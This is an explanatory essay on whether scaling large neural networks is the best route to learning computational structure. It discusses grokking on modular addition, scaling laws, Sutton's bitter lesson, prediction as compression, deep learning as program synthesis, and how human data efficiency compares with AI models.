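# Is Scaling General-Purpose AI Models the Best Way to Discover Computational Structure?

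## What it means for a learning system to discover structure

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs acquire abilities from examples, rather than from instructions written by a person. Since about 2020, one method has dominated the field. Developers train a single large neural network on a broad body of text, code and images, and to get a stronger system they train a bigger network with more data and more computing power. The result is a general-purpose model, a single network that people use for many tasks and that has little knowledge of any one task built in. Researchers use the term "scaling" for enlarging these models while keeping the basic method.

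General-purpose AI models learn grammar, arithmetic and programming techniques that nobody wrote into them. Researchers disagree about whether scaling is the best way to learn such rules from data, and whether a more efficient learning algorithm could replace it. Much of the dispute depends on what counts as having found a rule, which simple arithmetic can define fairly precisely.

### A table or a rule

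Addition modulo 113 is addition on a loop of the numbers 0 to 112. You add two of them as usual, then subtract 113 if the result is 113 or more. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), 55 + 71 = 13, because the ordinary sum is 126 and 126 − 113 = 13.

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions of this kind. A complete table with one entry per question gives the same answers as the two-step rule above, so nobody could tell them apart by asking questions. Deleting an entry leaves the table without an answer to that question but doesn't affect the rule. Switching to a loop of 127 numbers would require 16,129 new table entries, but only one number in the rule would have to change.

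Computational structure is a rule, procedure or intermediate quantity that produces many outputs, as opposed to a stored list of those outputs. Reusable structure serves many tasks or inputs, including ones that did not appear in training. The rule for 113 is computational structure, and its "add, then wrap around" step is more widely reusable because it also works for clock times and days of the week.

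A learner usually sees only part of the table. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on 30% of the pairs, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest. The network soon answered every training question correctly but still failed on most of the others, much as a stored list of answers would. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. The researchers examined the network's internals and found a general procedure that turns the numbers into rotations around a circle.

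A system that had only memorized 3,800 answers could not supply the other 8,900, so success on unseen questions is good evidence of structure here. It is weaker evidence in messier domains, where an unseen question may be so similar to a seen one that a system could answer it by approximate matching against a large list of memorized answers.

The 3,800 examples do not determine the missing entries, either. Any way of filling them in fits the examples equally well, so something in the learner has to favour the rule. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) review research on this inductive bias, a learner's preference among solutions that fit the data equally well, in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*. The bias can come from the network's design or from the training procedure. In the modular addition experiments, a good part of it came from regularisation that steadily shrank the network's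 parameters towards zero. Without regularisation, the late jump in accuracy did not happen.

Structure also comes in degrees. The blog essay *Achieving AGI Intelligently* gives an example from astronomy. One could store the position of every planet at every moment, or use Kepler's ellipses, or use Newton's laws, which explain more with fewer numbers.

What counts as structure depends on the learner, too. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure of the structural information that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, separate from the content that remains random to it. A good pseudorandom number generator is a short program, so in one sense its output is all structure. But to a learner with a realistic amount of computation and no access to the secret starting value, the output is noise. Limited computation can also give a learner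 more structure to learn. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that evolves under a few simple rules, a learner that lacks the computation to simulate every cell does better by learning the recurring moving shapes, which are not written into the rules. Finzi and colleagues suggest that circuits learned this way can be reused on new tasks, though their measure does not guarantee usefulness for any particular task.

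### How training works

A neural network is a large arithmetic formula arranged in layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that each layer consists of simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells, and that each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of that connection, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the result on. The weights make up nearly all of the network's parameters. Before training, both the weights and the network's output are random.

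Gradient descent turns that random network into a useful one by repeating a short cycle:

1. Run a small batch of examples through the network.
2. Compute the loss, a single number for how wrong the outputs were.
3. Work out, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. This collection of slopes is the gradient.
4. Move every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

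In symbols, new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient, where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Nothing in the training cycle specifies whether the network should learn rules or tables, so it ends up with whichever it reaches through a series of small downhill steps.

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training for a language model. Developers split a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the network to predict each token from the ones before it. The network outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the loss depends on the probability p that it gave to the correct one. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes this in terms of surprisal, −log₂ p. The surprisal is 1 bit if the model gave the correct token a probability of one half, 3 bits if it gave one eighth, and zero if it was certain.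 Pretraining loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the average surprisal per token on data the model has not seen.

Surprisal is also the number of bits that an ideal compression program would need to store the token, so Greene could measure how well models predict text by compressing files. On news articles from 2026, published after the models' release, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters needed 0.80 bits per byte of text. Models from the same family with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters needed 0.66 and 0.60 bits, while the ordinary compression program gzip needed 3.03.

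Like the table, a program could compress any file to almost nothing by storing a copy of it, so a fair count has to include the size of the program. The smallest model's weights take up 600 megabytes, while the news sample was 1 megabyte, so the weights save space overall only if they are used to compress far more text. Greene estimates that this model begins to beat zstd, a stronger conventional program than gzip, at around 2.9 gigabytes of text.

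Loss is still a crude measure of structure. It averages over every token, and it falls both when a model learns a rule and when it memorizes additional common phrases.

Post-training follows pretraining, and much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward may come from human preferences, but for mathematics and code it more often comes from a program that checks the model's many attempts at each problem. The news outlet Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) credits this method with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, while noting that most of the models' knowledge still comes from pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training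 and from extra computation at the time of use. People who argue about "scaling" today often include these kinds of computation, although the best-known scaling formulas cover only pretraining.

### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as parameters, data or compute grow. The standard one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted their losses with

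L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

- L is the pretraining loss.
- N is the number of parameters.
- D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the floor, the loss that a perfect predictor would still have because text is partly unpredictable.
- A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from having a network of limited size.
- B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from having trained on limited data.
- A, B, a and b are constants that come out of the fit. The exponents a and b set how fast the two extra terms shrink.

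The last two terms together are the reducible loss. Halving the data-limited part, B/Dᵇ, requires 2^(1/b) times as much data. That is about 10 times as much if b = 0.3 (2^3.33) and about 1,000 times as much if b = 0.1 (2^10).

The 2022 fit had E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, with loss in natural-logarithm units instead of bits. Hoffmann and colleagues also trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For that model size and amount of data, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. The floor accounts for 1.69 of this, limited size for 0.08 and limited data for 0.16. Halving that 0.16 would take about 12 times the data, nearly 17 trillion tokens, and would reduce the total only to 1.86.

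*A Universal Compression Theory for Lottery Ticket Hypothesis and Neural Scaling Laws* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) includes an estimate of how much data a larger scaling exponent, b, could save. A child hears roughly 100 million words by the age of ten, while a large model trains on about a trillion tokens. If the model had human-like command of language with an exponent of 0.1, an exponent of 0.15 would bring it to the same level on the child's 100 million words. This back-of-the-envelope calculation holds everything else in the formula constant, but it shows how a modest increase in b could reduce the data needed by a factor of 10,000.

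The comparison with a child concerns data efficiency, also called sample efficiency, which is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Compute efficiency is how little computation it needs. Improving compute efficiency can require more data, as it did with Chinchilla. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer can use fewer parameters and more tokens, or the reverse, with the same compute. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data, and it performed better across a wide range of tests.

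The original scaling-law constants have been superseded. The first widely used fits, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, had no floor term E, and leaving it out changes what an exponent measures. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) shows this for compute, where the Chinchilla exponent is about 0.15 for the reducible loss, but a fit of the total loss to the same data gives about 0.05. Some of the spread between published exponents therefore comes from measuring different quantities.

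Researchers disagree about how constant the exponents are. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, note that the Chinchilla data exponent was 0.28 in the original paper and 0.37 in a later replication. They argue that both values are near one third, that general features of today's networks keep the exponent there, and that only the coefficients, A and B in the formula above, vary with data and design. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) instead ties the data exponent to properties of language. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds that the 2022 formula fits its own data relatively poorly and prefers an exponent that varies with model size. Lavie and colleagues warn that even the power-law form may be partly an artefact of restrictive fitting.

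In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to adding the two terms, which assumes that model size and data affect the loss independently. Their measurements show that the two interact. They raise the sum of the two reducible terms to a further power k, where k = 1 gives the old formula. This reduced the average error on the largest held-out runs in their own collection from 5.2% to 0.7%, but on another team's runs only from 2.5% to 2.3%. The old formula is least accurate where size and data are most out of balance, so it deserves less trust in arguments about a huge network that learns from very little data.

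The disagreements matter less for growth in compute. Liu and Gore's theory implies a compute exponent of one sixth when parameters and data grow in the best proportion, and the two fits in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* give 0.16 and 0.18. With these exponents, halving the reducible loss takes roughly 50 to 75 times the compute. The theories differ mainly on what a better method could change. If Liu and Gore are right, improvements within the present family of networks multiply efficiency by a constant without changing the slope, and a steeper slope would need a different kind of system.

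### Three claims and four positions

"Scaling works" means that larger models trained on more data with more compute keep getting better without changes to the basic method. Calling scaling the best method now available compares it with the other methods people have, and calling it the final method compares it with every method that people or machines will ever invent.

A person can accept that scaling works and that no available method beats it, yet deny that it is final. Comparing existing methods cannot show that a better one is impossible. A researcher in the 1970s could reasonably have thought that hand-written rules worked and outperformed the neural networks of the day, but neural networks later replaced them. In an interview quoted by Transformer, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, put the chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing at roughly 50%, which leaves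 room for a successor to scaling. A person can also accept only that scaling works. *Achieving AGI Intelligently* grants that scaling alone would reach artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, human-level ability across the board), if energy and data were unlimited, but holds that a more intelligent route exists because both are limited.

Four positions organise the debate.

- Scaling is the best route, because intelligence comes from simple units and simple learning algorithms applied to varied experience at great scale, as Gwern Branwen's essay on the *scaling hypothesis* puts it.
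- A far more data-efficient learner is possible, because humans already learn from a tiny fraction of the data, a gap that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel lays out in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026).
- Progress needs a different kind of learner, such as the systems that Yann LeCun wants to build around predictive models of the world, or David Silver's agents that learn by trial and error without human data.
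- Scaled models will find their own replacement, which is how Patel describes the leading laboratories' plan: automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers solve data efficiency.

The last position is right only if scaling works but is not the final method. People who believe a more data-efficient learner is possible don't have to abandon scaling before someone builds one.

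## The case that scaling is the best route

### The bitter lesson

The case for scaling began as an argument from history. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computing power eventually work best, by a large margin. Computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, but researchers tend to work as if the amount available to them were fixed. If it were, about the only way to improve a program would be to build in human knowledge of the problem. But over slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that can't.

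Sutton gives four examples. The chess program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible moves. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to encode the way people understand positions, and they complained that brute force was not a general strategy and not how people play. The same pattern appeared in Go about 20 years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into avoiding search by exploiting special features of the game, but that work proved irrelevant or worse once others applied search at scale and had programs learn to evaluate positions by playing against themselves.

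In the 1970s, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Systems with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to hidden Markov models, statistical models that used much more computation and much less knowledge of speech. Deep learning later used even more computation and even less knowledge of speech. Early vision researchers wrote programs that looked for edges, cylinders or other hand-designed features. Modern vision networks build in only convolution, which applies the same small detector across the whole image, and a few similar assumptions.

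Sutton concludes from these cases that built-in knowledge helps at first, but the gains level off and the knowledge eventually gets in the way. Search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving with more computation. He therefore argues that developers should build in only "meta-methods" that can find the world's complexity for themselves, not what people have already discovered about it.

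Sutton draws his lesson from four cases he chose himself, not from a survey, and he doesn't count the general methods that failed to scale. The methods that lost in these cases all relied on knowledge of a single domain that people had built into them, so none of the cases compares a general learner with a more efficient general learner. The lesson also isn't specific to language models, and Sutton has since become a critic of them.

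### Why a large model would stop memorizing

The historical pattern doesn't explain why a bigger network should find rules instead of storing more answers. Gwern Branwen proposed a mechanism in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word of internet text, yet it could do some arithmetic, translate and unscramble anagrams after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Branwen had expected the benefits of scale to start fading before 100 billion parameters, but they didn't.

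Branwen pictures a large network as a huge collection of small sub-models, each fitting some part of the data. Sub-models that memorize fragments or rely on superficial features are the easiest to represent and the quickest to learn, so they appear first. A network can probably store tens of thousands of solved additions in the space that a general procedure for addition would take up.

Suppose the rule for addition takes up as much space in a model as 30,000 stored sums. If the training text contains 5,000 different sums, a table of them takes a sixth of the space the rule does. If it contains 3 million, the table takes 100 times as much space as the rule, and the model can't use those parameters to reduce its error on everything else. Once the text contains more than 30,000 different sums, the rule is the most compact way to predict them accurately, so the simplest accurate model of arithmetic,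 in Branwen's words, "just is arithmetic".

The same reasoning applies to learning across tasks. Internet text contains many tasks that differ slightly from each other, and learning a general procedure for working out the task from a few examples takes fewer resources than learning each one separately. Branwen uses this to explain GPT-3's ability to learn from its prompt, which researchers call meta-learning, and suggests that GPT-2 was too small, or trained too briefly, to develop this ability.

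This account depends on the variety of the data as well as the size of the network. Branwen points to experiments with procedurally generated video games. Agents trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels individually and got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to succeed on levels they had never seen.

One difficulty is that a larger network also has more room to memorize answers. Branwen suggests that the many overfitted sub-models disagree with each other and average out, which leaves a preference for simple solutions. He draws this from several heavily debated theories, so it is more of a research programme than a result. The mechanism also works only where examples are plentiful. If a subject appears in the training text only a few dozen times, memorizing it still takes less capacity than learning its structure, so training does not push the model to stop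 memorizing.

### Prediction and compression

Information theory gives a more exact version of the idea that rules are cheap, because a model's total surprisal over a text, at −log₂ p bits per token, is also the size of the compressed file. Take the last three words of "I really like chocolate", a sentence that Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses to explain pretraining loss, and two models with invented probabilities:

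- Model A gives the three words probabilities of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2, so they take 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 bits.
- Model B gives them 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, so they take 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 bits.

Model B predicts better, which is equivalent to compressing better. Arithmetic coding turns the model's probabilities into a file, and Greene notes that for long texts the file's size comes within a couple of bits of the theoretical total. A recipient who runs the same model gets the same probabilities and can reverse the process exactly.

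A compressor can also be used as a predictor. If it needs L extra bits to encode some continuation of a text, it in effect gives that continuation a probability of 2⁻ᴸ. Barry (2026), in *Can gzip be a language model?*, primed gzip with Shakespeare and searched for the continuations that compressed best. The result had speakers' names in the right places and phrases such as "Pray now", mixed with non-words. gzip saves space by pointing back to repeated strings in the last 32 kilobytes, so it predicts about as well as a small table of recent phrases can. The equivalence means that a compressor predicts as well as it compresses, not that every compressor is intelligent.

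Limited computing power complicates the link between prediction and compression. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Pass, 2026) proves that next-token predictors are equivalent to compressors that preserve the order of their inputs, with an additive gap in error of at most 2. The restriction to order-preserving compressors is necessary if and only if one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most cryptographers believe they exist.

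The restriction could matter because some structure is available to a compressor that can use the whole file but out of practical reach for a next-token predictor. For example, a file might list the product of two enormous prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. A compressor can store just the primes and recompute the product. A next-token predictor processes the product first and would have to factor it to predict the primes, which is impractical for numbers that large.

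A fair measure of compression counts the model's weights as part of the compressed size. *tufazip* (He, 2026) keeps the stored weights small by training a transformer, the network design behind today's language models, while it compresses one billion bytes of Wikipedia. It starts from a small trained network that takes up 4.33 megabytes, expands it to 163 million parameters, and updates the parameters as it works through the file. The decoder repeats the same updates, so the final weights don't need to be stored. The total, including the initial weights and the decoder, is 105.39 megabytes, or about 0.84 bits per byte.

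The network must therefore have found regularities whose benefits outweighed their overhead. He's entry took second place on a benchmark that has run for over 20 years. It was the best entry to rely on a neural network alone for its predictions, as the winner also used something else.

### Compression as the source of ability

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, bases his account of modern AI on this equivalence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that the separate techniques that seem to lie behind each AI capability are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. He proposes perplexity, the exponential of pretraining loss, as a shared measure of progress, and published OpenAI's loss figures. According to Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), these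 losses have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025.

On this view, reinforcement learning and similar methods draw out what the model learned in pretraining. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, describes OpenAI's first successful work on reasoning models, in 2023, as "unlocking" pretrained models' capability to form chains of thought. Raschka similarly says that pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it.

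The main evidence against giving pretraining this much credit is that models have improved a great deal without compressing much better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's perplexity figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

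In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models whose weights anyone can download. Scores on a composite index of capabilities rose 52% as fast among reasoning models with the same perplexity as among the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). That figure would be close to zero if loss alone determined ability. Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for the leading closed models.

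Pachocki concedes part of this. According to 杨 (2026), *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, a Chinese-language news summary of his post, he grants that chains of thought can greatly improve a model's performance without lowering its perplexity. He can still say that the ability was latent in the pretrained model, but if every skill that appears later counts as latent, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the claim. Post-training for mathematics and code also adds information that was not in the pretraining text, namely which of the model's own attempts succeeded. A more defensible claim is that most of what the later methods achieve requires pretraining, which is compatible with Ivanov's result.

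### Deep learning as program synthesis

In January 2026, the researcher Zach Furman combined many of these ideas into the hypothesis that deep learning works because it performs a tractable form of program synthesis, searching for simple programs that explain the data. Program synthesis means constructing a program from examples of what it should do. Furman stressed that the hypothesis was neither new nor finished.

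The argument begins with an ideal learner. If the physical world follows computable rules, a program could in principle have generated whatever data we observe, but infinitely many programs fit any finite set of observations. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed considering all of them and giving shorter ones more weight. In Solomonoff induction, a program ℓ bits long starts with weight 2⁻ˡ, so each extra bit halves its starting weight. The learner predicts with the weighted mixture of all programs, and observations shift the weight towards programs that predict well.

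The guarantee behind this method follows in one line from the code lengths above. Let P(x) be the probability that some program of length ℓ gives to the data x, and M(x) the probability that the mixture gives. The mixture contains that program with weight 2⁻ˡ, so M(x) is at least 2⁻ˡ × P(x), and therefore

−log₂ M(x) ≤ ℓ − log₂ P(x)

Solomonoff's learner needs at most ℓ more bits to encode the data than the best program of length ℓ, however long the data are. For a program of 8,000 bits (one kilobyte), the excess over a million tokens is at most 0.008 bits per token. The guarantee holds even if the data aren't simple. Furman warns against proofs that require simple data, because they assume their conclusion.

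No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, and even approximate versions take exponential time. There are about 10³⁰ bit strings of length 100, and useful programs are much longer than that. Furman thinks gradient descent may find similar solutions in a completely different way. He uses "program" to mean a solution composed of simple pieces that each take only a few inputs, because a piece that took every input at once would just be a lookup table.

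Researchers have found such solutions in a few networks that are small or unusually easy to interpret, including the one that learned modular addition. Furman accepts that these networks could be exceptions, and bases the rest of the case on three puzzles about deep learning in general.

The first question is how a network of practical size can represent what it learns. A well-known theorem shows that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if it has enough units, but the number needed can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. For arbitrary smooth functions, the number of parameters needed for an error of ε grows at least as fast as ε^(−d/r), where d is the number of inputs and r measures smoothness. With ε = 0.1 and r = 2, this expression equals 10⁵ for ten inputs and 10⁵⁰ for a hundred. A one-megapixel image has about a million inputs, yet networks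 classify such images well.

The functions that matter in practice must therefore be far from arbitrary. Furman's explanation is that they are compositional, meaning they break down into small reusable steps. Networks can represent any reasonably small circuit of logic gates without an exponential number of units. Theorists have also constructed functions that deep networks can represent with far fewer units than shallow ones, and these functions tend to be computed step by step. As Furman says, many of the constructions are artificial, so they support the explanation only as a group.

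Large networks often generalize well to new data, even though classical statistics predicts that a model with far more parameters than it needs will fit the noise in its training data and fail on new data. In a 2017 experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained the same image classifier once on correct labels and once on random ones. It fitted both sets almost perfectly, but only the version trained on correct labels worked on new images. Network size can't explain the difference, because it was the same in both cases. Furman's account is that training finds a short program that connects real images to their correct labels, but falls back on a lookup table for random labels because no short program produces them.

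Separately trained networks also tend to end up alike. Researchers can often use a simple linear transformation to translate the internal activity of one vision network into that of another with a different design. The first layers of such networks resemble cells in the visual cortex of primates. One would expect these similarities if a task had only a few good programs and different searches kept finding them. Furman notes that gradient descent might instead lead networks to the same kind of solution whether or not better ones exist. This matters for scaling because a different learning algorithm might then find structure that today's networks miss.

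### What the hypothesis leaves unexplained

Furman names two gaps. The first, the representation problem, is that programs are discrete while a network's parameters vary smoothly. The parameters can change gradually from a network that runs program A to one that runs program B, with no obvious point at which A becomes B. The claim that "networks learn programs" is not precise until we can say which program a set of parameters implements. One clue is that networks contain degeneracies, which are directions in which the parameters can change without affecting the output. For example, if a unit never activates, changing its outgoing weights has no effect, and the network behaves like a smaller one. Degeneracies could therefore allow the size of the learned program to change during smooth training.

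The search problem is that nobody can fully explain how gradient descent finds good programs. Program length does not appear in the loss, and each training step uses only local information. Furman suspects that simple programs lie along the path to more complex ones, which would let training build the complex programs piece by piece, but calls this idea speculative.

Readers raised further objections in the comments. One cited a task in which a network had to make several easy image judgments and output whether an odd or even number of them were true. A network trained only on the final answer stopped learning at about four judgments. With separate feedback on each judgment, it could handle up to 20. A compact program existed in both cases, but gradient descent needed help to find it. Furman agreed that there is a substantial gap between gradient descent and an ideal learner. He added that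 gradient descent cannot efficiently learn the pseudorandom functions used in cryptography, even though a large enough network could represent them.

Another reader objected to Furman's use of the word "program". In the theory Solomonoff helped found, any string that a computer can run is a program, so a network with its weights is already one, whether or not it has memorized its data. Furman's narrower definition avoids making the hypothesis trivially true, but the definition alone then has to distinguish a rule from a table, which raises the representation problem again. A third reader pointed out that a fixed circuit of logic gates, which Furman had described as a universal model of computation, can't compute everything that a general computer can. Furman conceded this and replied that a suitable family of circuits, one for each input size, can.

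These objections don't resolve the three puzzles, but they weaken the inference from "networks find simple programs" to "networks find whatever simple programs there are". A claim that scaling is the final method would need the second, stronger statement to be true.

### Reading the bitter lesson in reverse

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts Sutton's pattern, in which the methods that won were general and used a lot of computation. But he argues it doesn't follow that every such method is sufficient for human-level AI. New algorithms sometimes replace old ones outright, he observes. GPT-3, for instance, contains no LSTMs, the general-purpose networks that researchers widely used for language before transformers.

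When GPT-3 was new, Byrnes thought it could develop ideas only a step or two beyond the concepts in its training data. He reasoned that a person builds on a new insight by first storing it in long-term memory, whereas GPT-3's weights were fixed, and it passed each word through 96 layers before starting on the next. He also believes that the brain has a dedicated algorithm for combining mental models. People who hear the phrase "banana blanket", for example, quickly assemble a model that fits it, perhaps a blanket with pictures of bananas. Byrnes was somewhat uncertain about GPT-3's limit and allowed that an augmented transformer might overcome it.

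Some readers replied that a model could use its own output as a scratchpad, and that GPT-3 answered some questions correctly only when the prompt encouraged it to talk through them. Another reader expected the first human-level system to have a GPT-like core with other components around it, as the Go program AlphaGo combined neural networks with search.

Later results have supported these replies. Reasoning models now write long chains of thought before they answer, and 杨, citing Pachocki's post, reports that OpenAI's models have solved a series of long-standing open problems in mathematics. The limit Byrnes expected did not hold for transformers that reason at length. His logical point still stands, because the question was settled by the models' performance, which nobody could have deduced from the bitter lesson. These models also needed a new training stage in addition to pretraining,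 although that stage is itself a general method that improves with computation.

Defenders of scaling can argue, without relying on the reversed inference, that among the general methods people have tried at great expense, gradient descent on large networks has kept improving for longest and on the widest range of tasks. Exhaustive program search becomes computationally infeasible while the programs are still tiny, and hand-built knowledge has a poor long-run record in the domains Sutton describes. This is good evidence that scaling is the best method now available, at least for someone with plenty of data and computing power.

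It is much weaker evidence that scaling is the final method. Solomonoff's bound describes a learner that uses data very efficiently. No machine can run that learner, but nobody has shown how close a practical algorithm could come. Sutton also wanted the search for good approximations to be "by our methods, not by us". If we apply that advice to learning algorithms, machines should look for a successor to gradient descent.

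## The case that a far more data-efficient learner is possible

The human brain is the main reason to think that a practical algorithm could come much closer to Solomonoff's ideal learner than today's models do. Children learn to speak, read and reason from an amount of language that would be a rounding error in a modern training corpus. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People learn skills comparable to those of AI models from far less data.
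2. They do so with a physical organ, and mostly within a single lifetime.
3. A machine could in principle carry out whatever learning procedure the brain uses.
4. A learning algorithm far more data-efficient than today's therefore exists, and people could build it.

Critics mostly don't dispute the third premise. They ask how large the gap would be in a fair comparison, and how much evolution had already contributed before a person was born. The conclusion is also fairly modest, since the better algorithm could still take a lot of compute to run or be hard to find.

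### How large the gap is

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that comes to 210 million words, close to his figure of about 200 million tokens. He estimates that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls the gap close to a million-fold.

A millionfold gap requires a corpus of 200 trillion tokens, which is high in that range. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay that argues against reading much into these comparisons, lists open models trained on about 15 trillion to 40 trillion tokens. It also cites a lower figure for people, 100 million words by age 13. That figure comes from the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train language models on a child-sized amount of text.

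| Language a person meets | Tokens a model trains on | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million, by adulthood | 15 trillion (Llama 3.1) | 75,000 |
| 200 million, by adulthood | 40 trillion (Llama 4 Scout) | 200,000 |
| 100 million, by age 13 | 40 trillion (Llama 4 Scout) | 400,000 |
| 200 million, by adulthood | 200 trillion (high in Patel's range) | 1,000,000 |

These ratios don't show how much data any one skill takes, because a model's corpus covers far more subjects than one person ever studies, so Patel also compares single skills. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. He estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even if you count the teenager's 16 years of prior physical experience. For office work, AI companies hire hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and grading criteria, and a model may attempt each practice task hundreds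 or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, describes the same problem as one of generalization. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, but more extreme, which would explain why they can score highly on difficult tests and still make elementary mistakes in ordinary work. OpenAI's models have since solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, which shows that heavy training can lead to new results, but not that it is efficient.

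### Whether the comparison is fair

The usual objection is that people don't start from nothing, because evolution has in effect pretrained the brain over hundreds of millions of years. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. Its roughly 3 billion base pairs can store 2 bits each, or at most 750 megabytes in total (Patel says 3 gigabytes), while leading models take up terabytes. He thinks evolution found something more like good training settings and loss functions, and that the equivalent of training the parameters still happens during a person's life.

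The genome is too small to store the brain's parameters, but evolution could still have contributed a great deal, because a short set of instructions can exclude a vast number of bad solutions. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a small artificial example. Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on about 160 million tokens of changing grid patterns, each produced by a different simple rule, before training it on text. It then learned 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a model that skipped the first stage, and reached up to 6% lower perplexity. It also beat a model whose first stage used 1.6 billion tokens of web text. The essay suggests that the patterns taught the model to infer hidden rules from context. The gain is far too small to explain the human advantage, but it came from data that contained no language.

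People's prior knowledge clearly matters. Dubey and colleagues (2018) altered a simple video game so that players could no longer recognize objects such as ladders and monsters. When the main visual cues were all hidden at once, players took over 20 minutes to finish, up from under 2. Hiding most of these cues barely affected a learning program that the researchers tested on a related game, because the program had never relied on them. But the experiment can't separate the knowledge players inherited from what they had learned since birth, and only the inherited knowledge supports the objection about evolution.

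Patel and Sutskever also offer answers that don't depend on the genome. Patel points out that even if pretraining stands in for evolution, a pretrained model still needs enormous amounts of data for each further skill. Sutskever grants that evolution may explain human talent for seeing and moving, but he doubts that it explains talent for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them.

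A second objection is that words are only a small part of what a child takes in. Yann LeCun estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old's eyes have delivered about 57 times as much data as a large text corpus. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* corrects several of his assumptions. Each fibre of the optic nerve carries about 10 bits a second, not 10 bytes, and the two eyes see much the same scene. Even with these corrections, a child's eyes have delivered about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits by age 12, roughly 15 times the information in a training corpus of 40 trillion tokens.

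Raw bits overstate how much there is to learn, because most of what reaches the eye is predictable from what came just before. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern Branwen notes that attempts to measure the content of images and sound usually find the equivalent of a few hundred or thousand tokens. Patel estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, with all the senses included. That makes the gap much smaller. A model trained on 40 trillion tokens would have 4,000 times as much data as a person who had taken in 10 billion, and only 100 times as much as one who had taken in 400 billion.

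Patel, Byrnes and Branwen all reply that people born blind or deaf are about as intelligent as everyone else. If the amount of sensory data explained human learning, losing most of it should impair intelligence far more. This is good evidence that no single sense supplies the missing data, but weaker evidence that language alone would be enough, since a blind child still has touch, hearing and a body to explore with.

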